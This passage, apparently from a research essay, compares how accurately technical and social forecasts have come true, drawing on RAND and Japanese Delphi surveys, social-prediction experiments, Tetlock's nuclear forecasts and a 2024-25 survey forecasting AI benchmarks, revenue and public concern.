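The technology category also mixes forecasts of what will be built with forecasts of how widely it will be used. Mullins explains that a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Counting the second kind as technology may narrow the gap.

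Mullins found no difference in accuracy between shorter and longer forecasts. The hit rate was 34% for forecasts of exactly ten years, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. Fye and colleagues had found that longer forecasts were less accurate. The margin of error probably explains some of Mullins's result, since a 10-year forecast can be three years off and still count as a hit, while a 30-year forecast can be nine years off.

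Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, although Muehlhauser's impression was that futurists' dates tend to be too early. But Mullins could measure the error in a date only when the event had happened, so the average leaves out the clearest cases of dates that were too early, which are forecasts of things that still haven't arrived, such as commercial fusion power.

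Mullins also concludes that every forecasting method beat a random guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. This figure assumes that the guesser picks a date up to 36 years ahead and that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. The test doesn't support this conclusion, because it could only show that a method was worse than guessing. Economic forecasts succeeded 19% of the time, and forecasts by experts succeeded 17% of the time in the version of the data used for the test.

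### What the RAND experts got wrong

Nearly all the expert forecasts in Mullins's sample came from Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's 1964 study for RAND, which introduced the Delphi method to a wide public. The study used more than 100 experts in fields such as space exploration, scientific breakthroughs and weapons, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* In a Delphi study, the organisers send experts the same questionnaire two or more times, with a summary of everyone's earlier answers before each new round. The experts can then revise their views without having to argue face to face.

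Only 11 of the 61 forecasts (18%) that Mullins's team checked came true on time. By contrast, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extended measured trends, got 19 of 28 (68%) right. Some of the RAND forecasts were hard to understand. The experts predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon, although the American army had already introduced the bazooka in 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed that they were misreading such forecasts.

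RAND itself later published a fierce criticism of the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that the technique was unreliable and that nobody had validated it scientifically. He thought the experts agreed because of group pressure, and found considerable evidence that laymen often gave the same answers. He also complained that organisers did not check the answers against independent evidence. He recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until someone had shown that it worked.

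His criticism applies to both technical and social questions. The RAND experts' low score is therefore a reason not to assume that technical forecasts are more reliable than social ones, even when specialists make them.

### Japan's surveys since 1971

The Japanese government did not take Sackman's advice. It has run a Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years since 1971, asking experts when each of a long list of developments will happen over the next 30 years. It has also checked how its earlier forecasts turned out, which few other forecasters have done.

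In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo 2011), Yoshiko Yokoo of the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) reported on the first five surveys, published from 1971 to 1992. Panels of experts judged whether each topic had been fully realised, partly realised or not realised. About 70% of the topics had been fully or partly realised by the ninth survey, in 2009 and 2010. That is far higher than in any of the American studies, but the rule was also far easier, because the panels did not compare the predicted year with the actual one. A topic that arrived 20 years late counted as realised.

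"Partly realised" could also mean very little. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came true more than five years early. One was that human efforts to use natural energy and produce less heat would bring the earth's heat budget into balance, which the panel judged had partly happened by the end of 2009. Another was artificial intelligence that imitates the way the brain thinks. Yokoo ran the institute's foresight surveys and so had some interest in a good result.

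In an earlier check, about 20 years after the 1971 survey, NISTEP found that 64% of 530 topics had been wholly or partly realised. That percentage is inflated because the 530 included the topics due before 1991 but, of the later ones, only those that had already come true.

The best figures for comparing the surveys allow each of them about 20 years. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), written in Japanese, gives these results:

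| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Topics about widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 19% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 25% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 31% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 26% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 27% |

The share of topics fully realised fell in every survey. Each topic is a claim that scientists will explain something, that engineers will develop it, that it will come into practical use, or that it will become widespread. The institute's researchers link the fall to the larger number of topics about widespread use in later surveys. They say these topics depend on social conditions and are hard to judge, so the panels often marked them partly realised.

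This is the closest the Japanese data come to comparing technical and social forecasts, and the result fits the usual pattern. However, the change in topics was too small to explain the whole fall. Topics about development and practical use shrank from 80% of the list in the 1971 survey to 67% in the 1992 survey. If 30% of those topics were fully realised and none of the others were, this change would have cut the overall figure by 4 points, from 24% to 20%. The actual fall was 18 points.

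A more likely explanation is that the forecasts became more ambitious. In the 1971 survey, 24% of topics had a short horizon, but in the 1992 survey fewer than 2% did. Developments that experts expected to take longer were less likely to be complete 20 years later, whether technical or social.

Yokoo's panels also recorded why topics had failed, in more detail than any of the American studies did. Technical problems were the most common reason, and in medicine and health care they caused more than 75% of the failures. One example is the HIV vaccine, which the experts expected by 2003.

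Social problems and lack of demand caused a larger share of the failures in the 1971 and 1977 surveys, which had more topics with a social side. The experts expected disposal of high-level nuclear waste by 2009 and organ transplants at nearly the rate of Europe and the United States by 2001, and both forecasts failed for social reasons. They also expected broadcast electronic newspapers to be in wide use by 2001, a failure the panel attributed to low demand. William Ogburn had doubted a similar machine in 1947 for much the same reason.

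This doesn't show that technical obstacles are harder to foresee than social ones, because most of the topics were technical to begin with. A technical failure also hides any social failure that might have followed. If a vaccine is never developed, nobody finds out whether patients would have refused it.

Experts have repeatedly pushed back the dates of some technical forecasts. In 1977 they expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading within the body by 1993. The next three surveys put the date at about 2000, then a few years later, then around 2010, and the ninth survey put it at 2023. Experts made the opposite error about cloning. Shortly before scientists announced in February 1997 that they had produced Dolly the sheep, experts in the sixth survey predicted that cloning farm animals from ordinary body cells would be possible by 2015. Yokoo attributes this to the survey method, which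 reports the middle opinion and so tends to miss a breakthrough that only a few people expect.

For two topics in the ninth survey, Yokoo reports both when the experts expected a technique to exist and when they expected it to be in general use. They expected the cancer drug to exist by 2023 and to be in general clinical use by 2032. They expected cheap, large thin-film solar cells that convert at least 20% of sunlight into electricity to exist by 2019 and to be in general use by 2027.

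Paired dates are close to an ideal test, because the same experts answer both questions about the same technology at the same time. In both of Yokoo's examples the technical date has passed but the social date has not, so neither pair can be fully scored yet. The latest large review, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), doesn't help, because the surveys it covers came before the ninth. In it, the Institute for Future Engineering checked 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys and again found about 70% fully or partly realised. General use is also only a question of adoption, so even when all the dates have passed, the pairs won't show how well experts foresee changes in laws or customs.

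### The scores together

The table below sets the main studies next to each other, along with Arb's grades for the three novelists.

| Study | Forecasts | What counts as a success | Technical | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 1,556 American predictions, 1890–1940 | True, or in the process of coming true | Under half overall | Effects significantly less accurate |
| Arb | 389 by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Judged right, with ambiguous cases left out | 51% | 35% |
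| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | 45% | Not scored |
| Mullins | 435 from 16 documents, 1964–2000 | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 37% | 33% |
| Yokoo | Topics from five Japanese surveys, 1971–1992 | Fully or partly realised, at any date | About 70% overall | Not scored separately |

The figures in different rows are not comparable. If experts in 1971 expected something by 1980 and it arrived in 2005, the forecast counts as a success under Yokoo's rule but a failure under Mullins's, which would have allowed a delay of less than three years. Albright's judges accepted 45% of the innovations in *The Year 2000*, while Mullins's team passed 12 of the 32 forecasts it checked from the same book, or 38%.

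Comparisons within a row are fairer, and technical forecasts did better in all three rows where such a comparison is possible. The novelists' gap of about 16 points is too large to be chance, but Mullins's gap of four points could easily be chance. Who made the forecasts may partly explain why the gaps differ. The novelists wrote about culture without much data, whereas many of the non-technical forecasts in Mullins's documents came from organisations such as the United Nations, which had long records of population and output. But the novelists, unlike most of Mullins's forecasters, were also forecasting the effects of technology, and the studies can't separate the two explanations.

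These figures also exclude developments that forecasters missed. If forecasters overlook social effects more often than they overlook inventions, all three comparisons understate the gap.

Scores vary at least as much within technical forecasts and within social forecasts as between the two. In Albright's study, forecasts about computers and communication scored about 30 points higher than those in every other technical field. In Mullins's, population forecasts scored 23 points higher than economic ones.

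## Which social outcomes can be predicted at all

Population forecasts have been more accurate than economic ones, which suggests that some social outcomes follow regularities a forecaster can use. The best evidence on which outcomes do so comes from studies unrelated to technology, so it can't show how well anyone foresees a technology's effects. But the forecasters in those studies had clear questions, plenty of data and a fixed scoring method, unlike the people who wrote about telephones and aeroplanes. If an outcome was hard to predict even under those conditions, someone forecasting the effects of a new technology is unlikely to do better on similar outcomes.

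### One music market, run eight times

Ordinary observation can't show whether people copying each other makes hits unpredictable, because each market has only one history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories of the same market. On their website, the Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

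Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared a song's share of all downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. If a song had 2% of the downloads in one world, 4% in a second and 6% in a third, the differences would be 2, 2 and 4 points, or 2.7 on average. To see how much of the difference was chance, they repeatedly split the visitors who saw no counts into two random groups and compared those. The worlds differed more than the random groups did. The worlds differed even more in a second experiment, in which the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

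Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52 Metro, which ranked 26th among visitors who could not see the counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered at the extremes, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well.

In both experiments, downloads were spread more unequally across songs in all eight worlds than among visitors who chose without seeing the counts. A forecaster could have learned that showing people the counts makes hits bigger, but could not have predicted which songs would be the hits. Salganik and colleagues add that success in any one world will look predictable afterwards, because the listeners there seem to agree about what is good.

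The experimental market had no advertising, critics or friends who talk to each other. The researchers expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have all three, and this would make the winners even harder to predict. They later repeated the experiment with a very different pool of participants and got similar results.

Salganik and Watts also tested the effect of false counts. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they inverted the songs' popularity, so that the site showed the least popular songs as the most popular. Among the 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real, much as a false rumor of insolvency ruined the bank in Merton's essay. But the very best songs recovered in the long run.

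### Individual lives

Copying can't be the only obstacle, because researchers also find it hard to predict what will happen to a particular family. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the others. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

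The organisers scored the predictions by R², which compares a forecaster with someone who predicts the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (sum of the forecaster's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and predicting the average for everyone gives an R² of 0. Although 160 teams entered, the best predictions scored only about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. If predicting the average typically missed a child's grades by 0.70 of a point, predictions with an R² of 0.2 would still typically miss by 0.63.

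The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and the same outcome (or something close to it) at age nine. Many teams did worse than this model. The teams used very different techniques, yet their predictions were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. They all predicted poorly for the same families, such as those with a child whose grades were unusually high or low.

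This makes it hard to blame any one team's method. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, attributes the limit mainly to the data and the process that produces the outcomes, because many unrecorded chance events happened between the survey and the outcome. But the same pattern would appear if the survey had left out a single important variable. The contestants had no genetic or geographic information, for example. The result also covers only six outcomes in one survey.

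*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reduced the last worry by extending the approach to hundreds of life outcomes. With one data source and one evaluation method, it found that the models predicted these outcomes poorly.

Dutch researchers held a similar contest with much more data. According to *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), 147 researchers tried to predict whether a person would have a child within three years, using detailed surveys and government registers that cover the whole population. Their predictions were only moderately accurate. *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* reports that the survey data gave slightly better predictions than the registers, so a larger dataset did not guarantee a better forecast.

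The organisers also simulated human reproduction to estimate how much of the error was unavoidable. Some couples trying for a child don't conceive in time, and some pregnancies fail, so even someone who knew every couple's intentions would make some wrong predictions. The best models were still less accurate than this limit allows, so better data or methods could improve them somewhat. The contest covers only one country and one event, though people often plan that event.

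The total number of births in a country is far easier to predict than which people will have a child. From 2019 to 2023, the Netherlands had about 164,000 to 180,000 births a year. A forecast that repeated the previous year's number each time would have been wrong by about 7% at most.

Errors about individuals cancel out in a total when the individuals act separately. Suppose each of 10,000 families has a 5% chance of eviction next year. Nobody can say which families will lose their homes, but 19 times out of 20 the total will be between about 457 and 543. If a recession doubles every family's risk at once, the total will be around 1,000, far outside that range. Errors also fail to cancel when people copy one another, as with the phones at dinner.

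### Averages for a whole country

National averages should therefore be fairly predictable until something affects everyone at once. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a chance to test this in May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann invited social scientists to forecast 12 measures of American society for each of the next 12 months. The measures included life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. The 86 teams that took part received more than three years of past data.

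The organisers compared the teams with three simple statistical rules: the past average, a random walk from the latest figure and a straight line through past figures. The social scientists beat all three on only one of the twelve measures, explicit bias about women and careers. They were more accurate than a sample of 802 members of the public on only four.

A second tournament began that November, with 120 teams and forecasts for six months. This time the teams had data from the first months of the pandemic, and they beat all three rules on five measures. But a straight line predicted polarisation more accurately than the teams did.

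Forecasts usually get worse as the horizon lengthens, but in the first tournament the forecasts for the first six months were worse than those for the last six. Many measures moved sharply when the pandemic began and then started to return to their earlier levels. Teams that had stayed close to the latest available figures therefore made larger errors at first than they did later.

Method seemed to matter somewhat. About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and they were less accurate than those that used past data. Simple statistical models were more accurate than complex ones, and a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. But which measure a team forecast mattered much more. Methods and team characteristics accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in accuracy, and adding the differences between measures raised this to 31%. Measures that had varied more in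 the past tended to be harder to forecast.

The main limitation is the timing, since the first year of a pandemic is hardly typical. The timing also makes the result interesting here, because a forecaster of a new technology also has to predict what happens when something new reaches everyone at once.

### Bombs and borders over 25 years

A year is short compared with the time a technology takes to change a society. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored some much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked people to estimate the probability that various countries would officially become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders, including successful secessions. He chose variables that seldom change to give the forecasters a fair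 chance. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists in the subject and the rest well-educated generalists.

The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The "frequency" column is a baseline that gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change happened, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

| Question | Horizon | "No change" | Frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
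|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists clearly beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On average, specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India a 71 to 75% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons over 25 years, while generalists gave them 51 to 54%. All three tested weapons in that time. The specialists were also better at dismissing countries that could have built a bomb and didn't, such as Taiwan and Japan. Both groups gave Iran about an even chance.

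*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, measured how well specialists distinguished countries that became nuclear powers from those that did not. Given one country of each kind, the chance that specialists had rated the first as more likely to become a nuclear power was 98% for five-year forecasts and 97% for 25-year forecasts. For forecasts about borders, the equivalent figure fell from 86% to 75%.

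The commentators gave similar explanations for the difference. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argued that forecasting depends on "causal regularity", meaning that the same few causes produce the outcome each time. Any country that builds a bomb needs the technology, the money and a motive, but borders move for various local reasons. Expertise helps most when the causes are regular but not obvious to everyone. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast suggested that generalists underestimate how hard it is to develop a nuclear weapon.

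These explanations partly support the idea that technical questions are easier to forecast. Both sets of questions were about what governments would do, but only one depended on whether engineers could build something. Specialists had an advantage on that set, and their accuracy lasted.

However, all the nuclear successes come from three countries, so a little luck could have made a large difference. The researchers say they chose easy questions in a calm period of history. They have proposed a follow-up from 2024 to 2049, so nobody will know for a long time whether the result holds.

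### Sorting the outcomes

The studies suggest that forecasters can often predict totals, variables that change slowly and things that tend to stay the same. They are much worse at predicting which person, product or place will be the exception.

| Easier to predict | Harder to predict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hits get bigger when people can see what others choose | Which songs become hits | Salganik and colleagues, on the Music Lab |
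| How many children a country will have next year | Which people will have them | *Births are difficult to predict*, with Dutch totals |
| Measures that have varied little | What a shock does to a measure in its first months | Forecasting Collaborative |
| Which few countries are likely to seek and get a bomb | Which borders will move, especially 25 years ahead | Tetlock and colleagues |

The left-hand column has exceptions, because a total is predictable only while its causes hold steady. American births jumped after the Second World War, and Poast points out that forecasts of population growth over decades are notoriously difficult.

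Some totals also look more predictable than they are. *Predictability of Complex Systems* describes an "illusory predictability" in forecasts of scientists' careers that use cumulative measures. Suppose a scientist has 1,000 citations and will gain between 0 and 100 next year. A forecast of 1,050 will be within 5% of the new total, even if nobody can predict where in that range the gain will fall. Forecasts were much less accurate for scientists early in their careers, who had accumulated less.

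### Where a technology's consequences fit

Some consequences of technology are easier to predict, such as the spread of cities that Wells foresaw and the average use of time that Anderson and Stoneman studied. Others are harder. The history of the car has in some ways played out separately in each rich country, and most of these countries now have roughly one car for every two people. But American cities made jaywalking an offence, while Britain never made it a general one. The comparison is rough, because countries started with different laws and copied each other. Still, someone in 1900 would have had a better chance of predicting mass car ownership than of predicting which countries would outlaw jaywalking.

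A forecast of "no change" does well on slow variables but is of very little use to people asking about a technology's consequences, who want to know where it will cause a departure from the trend. The nuclear specialists' results are encouraging because they identified the exceptions, while a forecaster who always predicted "no change" would have missed all of them.

Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions may be enough to reproduce the specialists' judgments: whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it feels threatened, and whether reassurance or pressure could stop it. Similar questions would have helped with some technologies. Kahn and Wiener listed digging with nuclear explosives as very likely in 1967, four years after the test ban treaty. Asking who could stop the project would have given them a good reason for doubt. Such a list is much harder to write for courtship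 or religion, where nobody knows which causes matter.

Forecasts of this kind are often conditional, and Poast thinks forecasters should be judged with the conditions in mind. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale violence if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. It would be safer to call it untested because its condition was never met, as with a forecast of what will happen if every family owns an aeroplane.

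It is harder to predict when an outcome will happen than whether it will. Suppose a country has a 5% chance each year of passing a law to restrict a new machine. The chance of it passing the law within 25 years is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%, so a forecaster can reasonably expect the law. But even the most likely year, the first, has only a 5% chance, so a forecaster who names a particular year has at least a 95% chance of being wrong.

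## How recent forecasts about AI have scored, technical against social

Many old forecasts were vaguely worded, gave no probabilities, and were judged decades later. Forecasts made in the 2020s about artificial intelligence often name a quantity and a date, usually a year ahead, and somebody checks the result. They also concern a single technology, so technical and social forecasts can be compared without using computers for one and birth rates for the other.

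### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest (2025), a website that explains developments in AI, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It asked about the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered at least some of the questions. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, later analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, an organisation that forecasts AI.

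The respondents were not typical of the public. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had some experience of working on AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. One would expect this group to be especially likely to overestimate AI's effects on society.

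Five of the questions were technical. Each was about the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in AI research, scored so that 1 matches a human expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs and feature requests from real software projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple office work on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred very hard math problems.

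Two more questions had numerical answers but concerned people. The first, a question about adoption, was the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The second was the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll.

Dividing the change that the median respondent expected by the change that happened puts percentages, dollars and RE-Bench points on one scale. A perfect forecast scores 1. A score of 0.5 means the median respondent expected half the actual change, and 2 means twice the actual change.

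| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Actual, end of 2025 | Forecast change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
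| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 |

The five benchmarks fall between about 0.6 and 1.3, and both questions about people fall outside that range. Respondents expected too little spending on AI and too much worry about it, so neither general enthusiasm nor general caution about AI's effects would explain both errors.

Two questions are a very small sample, however, and the revenue forecast looks worse on this scale than on others. Revenue tends to multiply, so comparing growth rates is fairer. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, and it grew 6.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the median forecast was about 66% of the actual growth, which is within the range of the benchmarks.

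The concern figure has a different weakness: the actual change was tiny. Gallup interviews about 1,000 adults a month, so the starting figure of 0.38% is about four people, the actual outcome of 0.625% is about six, and the forecast of 2% is 20. Averaging over a longer period in 2024 gives a starting figure of 0.45% and raises the ratio of forecast change to actual change to 8.9. Using the single reading for December 2025, which was 1%, as the outcome lowers the ratio to 2.6. The forecasters expected far too much change in every version, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

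A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong for every benchmark and for revenue. For public concern, it would have missed by a quarter of a percentage point, while the median respondent missed by 1.4 points. The share of people naming technology as a concern had stayed around or below half a per cent for months, but respondents expected it to change as fast as the technology did.

### Starting figures that moved

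On 20 December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to AI Digest, that score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards made forecasts that were slightly too high.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The later group, two thirds of the total, had already seen about half of the following year's rise. The overall median of 40% therefore combines forecasts that were much too low with forecasts that were a little too high, so its near-perfect accuracy on FrontierMath was due in good part to luck.

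Other starting figures were out of date. AI Digest told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had measured 45% for an earlier OpenAI model. Starting from 45%, the forecasters expected 0.46 of the actual change, almost as bad as their result on revenue. For SWE-bench Verified, AI Digest did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3, because the model had five attempts at each problem. Counting it raises the ratio of expected to actual change from 1.3 to 1.8.

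The final figures were also somewhat uncertain. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems. Allowing for all these uncertainties, the technical forecasts range from about 0.5 to 1.8. The revenue forecast, at 0.44, is barely distinguishable from the worst of them, and only the forecast of public concern is clearly outside that range.

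### Why revenue grew faster than expected

Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, which would be lower. Epoch AI read respondents' 33 explanations for this forecast and doubts that the confusion was common, since nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the whole year. The starting figure was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

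Respondents could have extrapolated more carefully from the revenue figures they were given. AI Digest showed them that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. At that rate it would reach $18.2 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's had risen from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and at the same rate would reach $6.3 billion a year later. The two add up to $24.5 billion, excluding xAI, which gives a ratio of 0.77.

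This baseline beats the median respondent, but its forecast depends on the period chosen. OpenAI's revenue grew only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024. Extending that two-month trend instead would have given a forecast of about $12 billion for the two companies, which is worse than the median. Farmer and Lafond's cost records usually covered many years, whereas a forecaster of AI revenue had about one year of data.

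Epoch AI suggests that the respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That may explain their error on revenue, but not their error on public concern, because Gallup had published figures on it every month.

### Guesses about companies inside technical forecasts

Some of the technical errors had social causes. Many respondents who explained why they expected a low score on Cybench argued that AI companies would be reluctant to report high ones. A model that does well in hacking competitions might also be able to hack real systems, and reporting a high score would bring scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks respondents overrated this reluctance. They also failed to extend the benchmark's existing trend, so it is hard to tell how much each mistake contributed.

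The answers to the survey's questions about danger depended even more on company behaviour. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, rated its models from low to critical on four kinds of risk. For each kind, AI Digest asked for the probability that OpenAI would give a model a higher rating by the end of 2025.

| Risk | Change in question | Median probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
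| Cyberattacks | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes, on Epoch AI's reading |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The Brier score for the three resolved questions is

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

which is slightly worse than saying 50% every time. The question about weapons does most of the damage. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI agrees with them. But the framework also set the high rating for a model that gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and there the respondents expected too little. Epoch AI adds that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and biology experts made the same mistake in another study.

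Even this result depends on a judgment about how to resolve the weapons question. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and began to track biological and chemical risks differently, so in mid-2025 AI Digest expected to leave the question unresolved. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. Without that question, the Brier score improves from 0.26 to 0.14.

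These questions are partly technical and partly social. Whether a model can help a novice make a weapon is a technical matter, but a company's staff decide what rating to publish. The institutional event that most disrupted the scoring was OpenAI's change to the framework, and AI Digest had no question about whether that would happen.

### How sure the forecasters were

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on the five benchmarks and 65% of the time on revenue and public concern together. Revenue was lowest at 58%, while concern (73%) was slightly higher than the Cybench benchmark (70%). So the typical respondent's confidence was about right for the benchmarks overall but too high for revenue.

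Respondents gave 906 such ranges, but everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so the ranges amount to only seven tests. One unexpected jump in revenue made dozens of respondents' ranges wrong at once.

The forecasters' broader beliefs about AI made little difference to how well they predicted benchmark results. Those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

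The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, described the results as the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness. Cotra had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had expected revenue of only about $17 billion.

Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. They had entered the survey a few months earlier. Larsen came 16th of 413 and Kokotajlo 41st, though Kokotajlo was eighth among those who answered before o3. According to the AI Futures Project, where both work, its staff did particularly well on Cybench and on public concern, which rose less than most respondents expected. Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred. Their results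 are not a score for the scenario, because the survey did not cover its many claims about governments and companies. But they show that people who expect dramatic technical progress in AI can still make sober forecasts about the public.

### Public concern a year later

By Gallup's measure, the respondents were still wrong in the autumn of 2026, though they might have been right about the direction of public concern and wrong only about the date. Gallup (2026) put the share naming technology at 1% in December 2025 and below 0.5% in January and February. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the share never exceeded 1% from March to September, though it reached 1% in both August and September. Cotra's forecast for December 2026 was 2%, with a 20% chance of a figure below 1% and a 20% chance of one above 7%.

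Other polls from the same months give a very different impression. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

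The difference comes mostly from the question. Each month Gallup asks people to name a problem themselves, and someone who would tell a pollster that AI is dangerous may still think first of prices or the government. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "jobs".

In the same September Gallup poll, AI's 1% matched the figures for abortion and for the environment and climate change, while guns got less than 0.5%. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports a Blue Rose Research poll in which AI mattered more to voters than any of those three issues. The two polls conflict less than they appear to, since Gallup's also put AI roughly level with some of the most familiar issues in American politics, though well behind the leading ones. *The Issues Voters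 Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' priorities in late October.

Cotra would have preferred to forecast AI's rank among issues, but knew of no regular poll that measured it. By late 2026, a forecaster who had expected AI to become as prominent as climate change could reasonably have argued that they were right, but would have been wrong if they had expressed that belief as "2% on Gallup's question". Benchmark scores usually correspond more closely to what forecasters believe, though an OSWorld score is only a rough guide to whether an AI system could do someone's office work.

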